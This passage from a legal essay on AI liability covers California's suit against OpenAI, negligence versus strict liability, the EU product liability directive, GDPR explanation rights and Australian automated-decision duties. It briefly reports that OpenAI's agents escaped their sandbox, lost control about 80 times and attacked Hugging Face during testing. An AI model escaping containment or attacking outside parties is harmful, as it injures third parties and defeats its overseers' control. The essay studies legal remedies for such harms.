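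California wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people lost because of them, and penalties of US$2,500 for each violation. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If a court counted only 80 losses of control, the penalties would come to US$200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be enormous if the court instead counted each customer whom OpenAI's safety statements misled.

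The nuisance claim is more doubtful. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by school districts against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Those cases concerned children's mental health, so they do not settle whether a state can use nuisance law against dangerous testing, but they suggest judges will be cautious about extending it to technology companies.

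The state also has trouble getting documents. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit may give the state a stronger way to get records, since a judge can enforce discovery.

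### Negligence or strict liability

In a negligence case, the claimant must identify a precaution that a reasonable deployer would have taken and show that it would probably have prevented the harm. Legal scholars disagree about whether this test works for systems whose behaviour nobody can fully explain. Some would replace negligence with strict liability, under which even a careful deployer pays for harm the system causes.

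Selbst described much of the difficulty in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020). Negligence depends on what a person could foresee, but users of an AI system often cannot predict its particular errors. A doctor who follows a program's advice may be unable to tell which recommendation is bad, and a court may conclude that a reasonable doctor would not have noticed the error either.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes treating the training and deployment of some advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, a category that has long included blasting with explosives. Researchers do not yet know how to make advanced systems reliably safe, so a developer can take every precaution a court would recognise and still create a serious risk. Under negligence, the victims of that remaining risk get no compensation. Under Weil's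 proposal the developer would be liable to them, which would give it a financial reason to look for safety measures that no judge or expert witness has thought of.

An older economic argument also supports strict liability. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell pointed out that negligence encourages people to be careful but does not make them consider whether to carry on an activity at all. Suppose that each year a chatbot saves its deployer US$5 million but causes US$6 million in harm to others, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a careful deployer pays nothing and keeps the chatbot running. It would lose US$1 million a year under strict liability unless it improved the chatbot or switched it off.

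Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The victim would not have to work out whether the fault lay with the model's developer, the company that adapted it or the business that used it. The Michigan claimants spent years on questions of this kind. Under the study's proposal, the companies could divide the cost among themselves after the victim was compensated.

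Choi argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that negligence directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems, and away from the technology. This is the best reason to keep it. A court asks whether those people tested the system, responded to warnings and followed their own procedures. California's case against OpenAI supports Choi's argument, since most of its allegations concern such conduct. In this respect, opacity obstructs a negligence claim less than Selbst's example suggests, because a court can decide whether engineers should have watched the network without anyone explaining the agents' reasoning.

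Strict liability could also discourage systems that make people safer. For example, doctors might give dangerous advice in 3 per cent of cases and a chatbot in 1 per cent. Doctors pay only for their careless errors. If the chatbot's deployer had to pay for all of the chatbot's errors, it might withdraw the chatbot, and more patients would be harmed. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Abbott made the related argument that the law should judge automated systems by negligence once they are safer than people.

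The strength of this objection depends on who benefits. The deployer can raise its price to cover the errors, and patients may be willing to pay more for better advice. But an AI company cannot charge an outsider such as Hugging Face for not being attacked, and the outsider gets nothing in return for the risk. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for harm to outsiders than for harm to a company's own customers.

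American law partly supports that distinction. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary, treats an activity as abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even with reasonable care, and is not in common use. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so a court would probably find that using an ordinary one does not meet the second condition. Testing agents that can attack computer networks is much less common, but it may not meet the first condition. A cyberattack may cause financial loss without damaging anyone's body or property, and if simply isolating the agent would have prevented the attack, reasonable care would have been enough.

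Strict liability still requires some evidence about the model. The claimant has to prove that the system caused the harm, and someone has to decide what counts as harm. An airline should plainly pay for a false statement about its own refund policy, but it is less clear what a company owes when a user regrets following a chatbot's reasonable opinion about a marriage. Product liability deals with this by requiring a defect, which again raises the question of what a better design would have done.

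That question can sometimes be answered. Suppose experts repeat the last part of a conversation many times and find that the deployed version gives a dangerous reply in 6 per cent of runs, while a version with a stronger filter does so in 2 per cent. If the filter never creates new dangerous replies, it would have prevented four out of every six, or about 67 per cent. A court could conclude that the filter would more likely than not have prevented the reply in the case before it. The experts would need the version that the person used, which the company may have retired, and their results would not show whether the person would have survived without the dangerous reply.

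If OpenAI strengthens a filter after a death, the change can also be evidence that a safer version was possible. California generally does not let claimants use such changes to prove negligence, because that might discourage repairs, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v International Harvester* (1974) that they are admissible in strict product liability cases. The claimants in the coordinated cases, who also allege negligence, therefore have a reason to pursue strict liability. Federal courts usually exclude such evidence in both kinds of case.

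The discovery and experts needed for a full negligence case would cost far more than a claim as small as Moffatt's is worth. Rivers avoided this problem by accepting the wrong answer as sufficient evidence of carelessness, which came close to holding the airline strictly liable. That seems fair when a business makes a false statement about its own prices or policies, because it knows the correct answer and can honour the answer it gave. Inferring carelessness in the same way when a chatbot's reply contributes to a death would be a much larger step. Claimants in those cases will probably need evidence of what the company knew about the danger, or a legislature willing to shift the burden of proof.

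## Laws that make the defendant disclose or bear the doubt

English criminal courts start by presuming that a computer was working. From 9 December 2026, however, courts in the European Union hearing certain injury claims will sometimes have to presume that a product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985. The old rules also imposed strict liability on manufacturers, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive covers products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026.

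### Products, losses and defendants

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now expressly treats software as a product. According to its recitals (explanatory notes), this includes AI systems, whether they run on a person's phone or in the cloud, and their developers count as manufacturers. Open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

The recitals also state that information is not a product, so a reader injured by bad advice in an e-book cannot use the directive. A chatbot company might argue that a dangerous reply is information too. The claimant could answer that, according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". The Florida judge in *Garcia* similarly distinguished an app's defects from the ideas it expressed, and European courts will probably have to decide where to draw the line.

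A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how people could be expected to use it, who it was meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Releasing a better version later does not by itself prove a defect.

The directive covers only three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
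- damage to property, except the product itself and things used exclusively for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that nobody used for work.

Claimants can also recover resulting losses such as lost wages, and compensation for pain and suffering where national law allows it. But purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. Most of the claimants in the earlier cases would get nothing. Amato lost a tax refund and Mobley lost the chance of a job. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and only individuals can. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures a customer, but not if it loses the customer's money.

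The directive also targets manufacturers and, if they are outside the EU, their importers and representatives. A hospital that licenses a diagnostic program is only a deployer, so a claim against it would need some other legal basis. A patient injured by the program can sue its maker, and the hospital's own carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes.

A deployer can become a manufacturer by putting its own name on a system, building one for its own use, or substantially modifying someone else's. A hospital that retrained a general chatbot to recommend drug doses might well be liable on the last ground. The use has to be commercial, but the recitals treat products made for a publicly funded service as commercial, so a public hospital could qualify, though it is much less clear that a department collecting welfare debts would.

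### How the presumptions work

A claimant who has sued and produced enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order may cover only relevant evidence that the defendant has, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can order measures to keep them confidential. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form people can understand, so handing over a model's weights may not be enough. Defendants can also ask for evidence from claimants.

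American and Australian litigants are used to discovery, but many European courts order much less of it. In its *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), DIHK, which represents the German chambers of commerce, objected that the disclosure rules conflict with basic principles of German civil procedure. It expects companies to need extensive paperwork to resist speculative disclosure requests, and wants stronger protection for trade secrets. The concern about cost is reasonable, but the cases of Houston's teachers and the sub-postmasters show how people can be harmed when a company or its supplier has the only useful evidence.

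The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Five presumptions help with this, and the manufacturer may rebut any of them. The last column gives examples of rebuttals it might attempt.

| What the claimant has to show | What the court presumes | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | Tests showing that the product was as safe as people could expect |
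| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Evidence that the product was safe despite the breach |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect | Evidence that someone had tampered with the product |
| The product is defective, and this kind of damage is typical of the defect | Causal link | Evidence of another cause |
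| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Evidence that the product worked properly, or that something else caused the harm |

The last presumption is the one written for opaque systems. As an example of excessive difficulty, the recitals mention a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must also present evidence that the defect or the link is likely.

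How much the presumption helps claimants will vary by country. German judges ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact, so having to show only a likelihood is a real advantage there. In Ireland, civil claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". That may be unlawful, because the directive generally forbids states from being more or less generous to claimants than it is.

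One defence lets a manufacturer avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under its control. AI companies may try to use this defence, since researchers often cannot explain why a model fails. But discovering a defect is easier than explaining it. If ordinary testing would have shown that a model gave dangerous answers to children, the defence should fail even if no one could explain why the model gave them. Finland does not allow this defence, according to Reed Smith, while Germany mostly does.

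A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software under its control or from its failure to supply a safety update.

### An example: the wrong dose of insulin

Suppose a company launches an app in February 2027 that recommends insulin doses from photographs of meals. A German woman with diabetes photographs her dinner and the app recommends 24 units, when she needs about 8. She collapses, spends three days in hospital and loses €4,000 in wages. The company tells her that its model is a trade secret.

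1. She sues the manufacturer, or its importer or representative if it is outside the EU. Her injury is a kind of damage the directive covers, and the lost wages follow from it.
2. To make the claim plausible, she produces a screenshot of the recommendation, her hospital records and a letter from a doctor about the correct dose.
3. She asks for the log of her calculation, the company's test results for similar meals, the complaints of other users and the model's weights. The judge thinks the weights are unnecessary and orders disclosure of the rest on confidential terms.
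4. The company refuses. The court must now presume that the app was defective, so she does not have to explain how it arrived at 24.
5. She still has to link the defect to her injury, because a refusal to disclose creates a presumption only about the defect. Her hospital records may be enough. She can also argue that a collapse is typical of an excessive dose, though the company may reply that this presumption requires an established defect and that hers is only presumed.
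6. The company may try to rebut the presumption. If its evidence shows that she had overridden the app's estimate and typed in three times the carbohydrate, the court may find that the app was sound, or reduce her compensation because she was partly at fault. If it has no evidence to offer, she should win.

If the company had obeyed the order, her expert might have read everything it disclosed and still been unable to explain why the app recommended 24 units. She would then rely on the presumption that applies when a defect is excessively difficult to prove. The expert could submit the same photograph 100 times, and if 30 of the recommendations were dangerous, that would be good evidence that a defect was likely. If the app had told her to inject 240 units, she could probably have relied on the presumption for obvious malfunctions without any disclosure.

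### Which countries have passed it

A directive requires member states to change their own law, and all 27 have until 9 December 2026 to do so. In late summer, Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the only three that had finished. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, dates the Bundestag's vote to 8 October and the law's publication to 27 October. By 4 December, Austria's government had finished consulting on a draft but had not yet put a bill to parliament.

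This delay matters because claimants generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company if the state has not put it into national law. Judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Someone who loses money because a state was late may be able to sue the state, but that is a slow and uncertain substitute for suing the manufacturer.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

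The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to deployers as well as developers. It was meant to help people who had to prove fault under national law. According to the text published by EU Monitor, they needed help because opacity can make it "excessively difficult, if not impossible" for an injured person to connect someone's fault with the damage.

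Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the developer or deployer of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken the relevant duty of care. A second presumption covered the link between the defendant's fault and the system's output. Suppose a bank ignored the instructions for a credit model and fed it out-of-date incomes, and the model rejected a woman's application. The court could have presumed that the bank's fault influenced the rejection if it probably had. The woman would still have had to prove that the rejection caused her loss, which could have been purely financial or come from discrimination, if national law gave compensation for it.

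As the German think tank cep points out, the proposal did not apply where an AI system had merely provided information for someone's decision, which left a large gap. In *Amato* a compliance officer applied the averaged figures, and UnitedHealth says its doctors make the decisions. Either deployer might have avoided the new rules by pointing to the human in the process.

Negotiators also had to decide which of a deployer's duties should count. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, requires some deployers to assess the effects of a high-risk system before using it. A 2024 paper from the Council of the EU raised the question of whether this duty was meant to protect claimants. If it was, skipping the assessment might have made a claim against the deployer easier.

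The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The decision is still controversial. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October debate in which Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

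Kokalari's argument does not address the complaint about compensation, since the AI Act relies mainly on regulators and fines. An earlier paper by the Council of the EU set out the case for liability rules. Victims of AI may face such high up-front costs that they never sue. If they do sue, judges may improvise to reach a fair result, so businesses cannot predict their liability or insure against it.

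The new product liability rules also weaken the supporters' case, because they already cover AI products that injure people or damage their homes. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI with an exploding phone charger, which is the kind of harm those rules cover. With the withdrawal, claimants mainly lost proposed help with claims against deployers and claims over financial loss or discrimination. Van Sparrentak also wants liability for testing and development, which the product rules do not obviously cover, because a manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service. The withdrawn proposal would still have required claimants to prove fault or persuade a court to presume it.

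### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: explaining a score

EU data protection law does give people one right that applies to deployers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a wholly automated decision with serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in February 2025.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which would not say enough about how it had judged her. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. It might be enough to tell her how far different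 personal data would have changed the result.

For example, a lender could tell a rejected applicant that the system would have accepted him if he had lived at his address for three years instead of one. He can check that against his own records without anyone inspecting the model. The lender can give this kind of answer for a trained model too, but the answer does not show that time at an address should affect the decision, or that the model treats other applicants the same way.

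The company had also claimed trade secrecy. The Court held that national law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That intermediary, which the Houston teachers did not have, weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

The GDPR also lets people claim damages for financial loss or distress from an organisation that breaks its rules. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a claimant must show actual harm, however minor, as well as a breach. It may be hard to show that a missing explanation caused a loss. A claimant has a better chance if the automated decision was itself unlawful, because the refusal of a loan or a contract can then count as the harm. The Court has also ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender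 "draws strongly" on it, so a company cannot always avoid these rules by having an employee confirm the result.

### Australia after the royal commission

Australia has chosen lighter duties. The Robodebt royal commission recommended openness and audits, as well as a consistent legal framework for automation in government, with clear routes to review. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. A year later the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework. It asked, among other things, what safeguards agencies should have to apply and when they should tell people that a computer was involved, but the consultation itself created no enforceable rights.

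Since September 2024, a separate government policy has required most federal agencies to publish statements about their use of AI. The policy is an instruction to officials, and members of the public cannot sue over a breach.

A duty under Australia's Privacy Act takes effect on 10 December 2026, the day after Europe's new product rules do. It applies to federal agencies and most larger businesses when three conditions are met.

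1. A computer program makes a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making it.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

The organisation's privacy policy must then list the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds in which they play a substantial part. This duty is broader than the withdrawn European proposal in one respect, because an organisation cannot avoid it by leaving the final step to an employee. It would probably have covered Robodebt even where an officer applied the figures.

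The duty requires the organisation to reveal too little. A department could comply by stating that it uses tax records in a program that helps to identify overpayments. It would not have to mention averaging, the one fact that showed what was wrong with the debts. The duty also does not give a person the right to an explanation of their own case, which the woman in Austria had.

A breach of the duty gives no direct right to damages. People can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can award compensation for an interference with privacy, but an incomplete privacy policy will seldom have caused an identifiable loss. Since June 2025 Australians have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy. The claimant has to show that the defendant intentionally or recklessly intruded on their private life or misused their information. Government agencies are exempt when they carry out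 their functions in good faith, so a person with an unlawful welfare debt would again have to prove something close to misfeasance.
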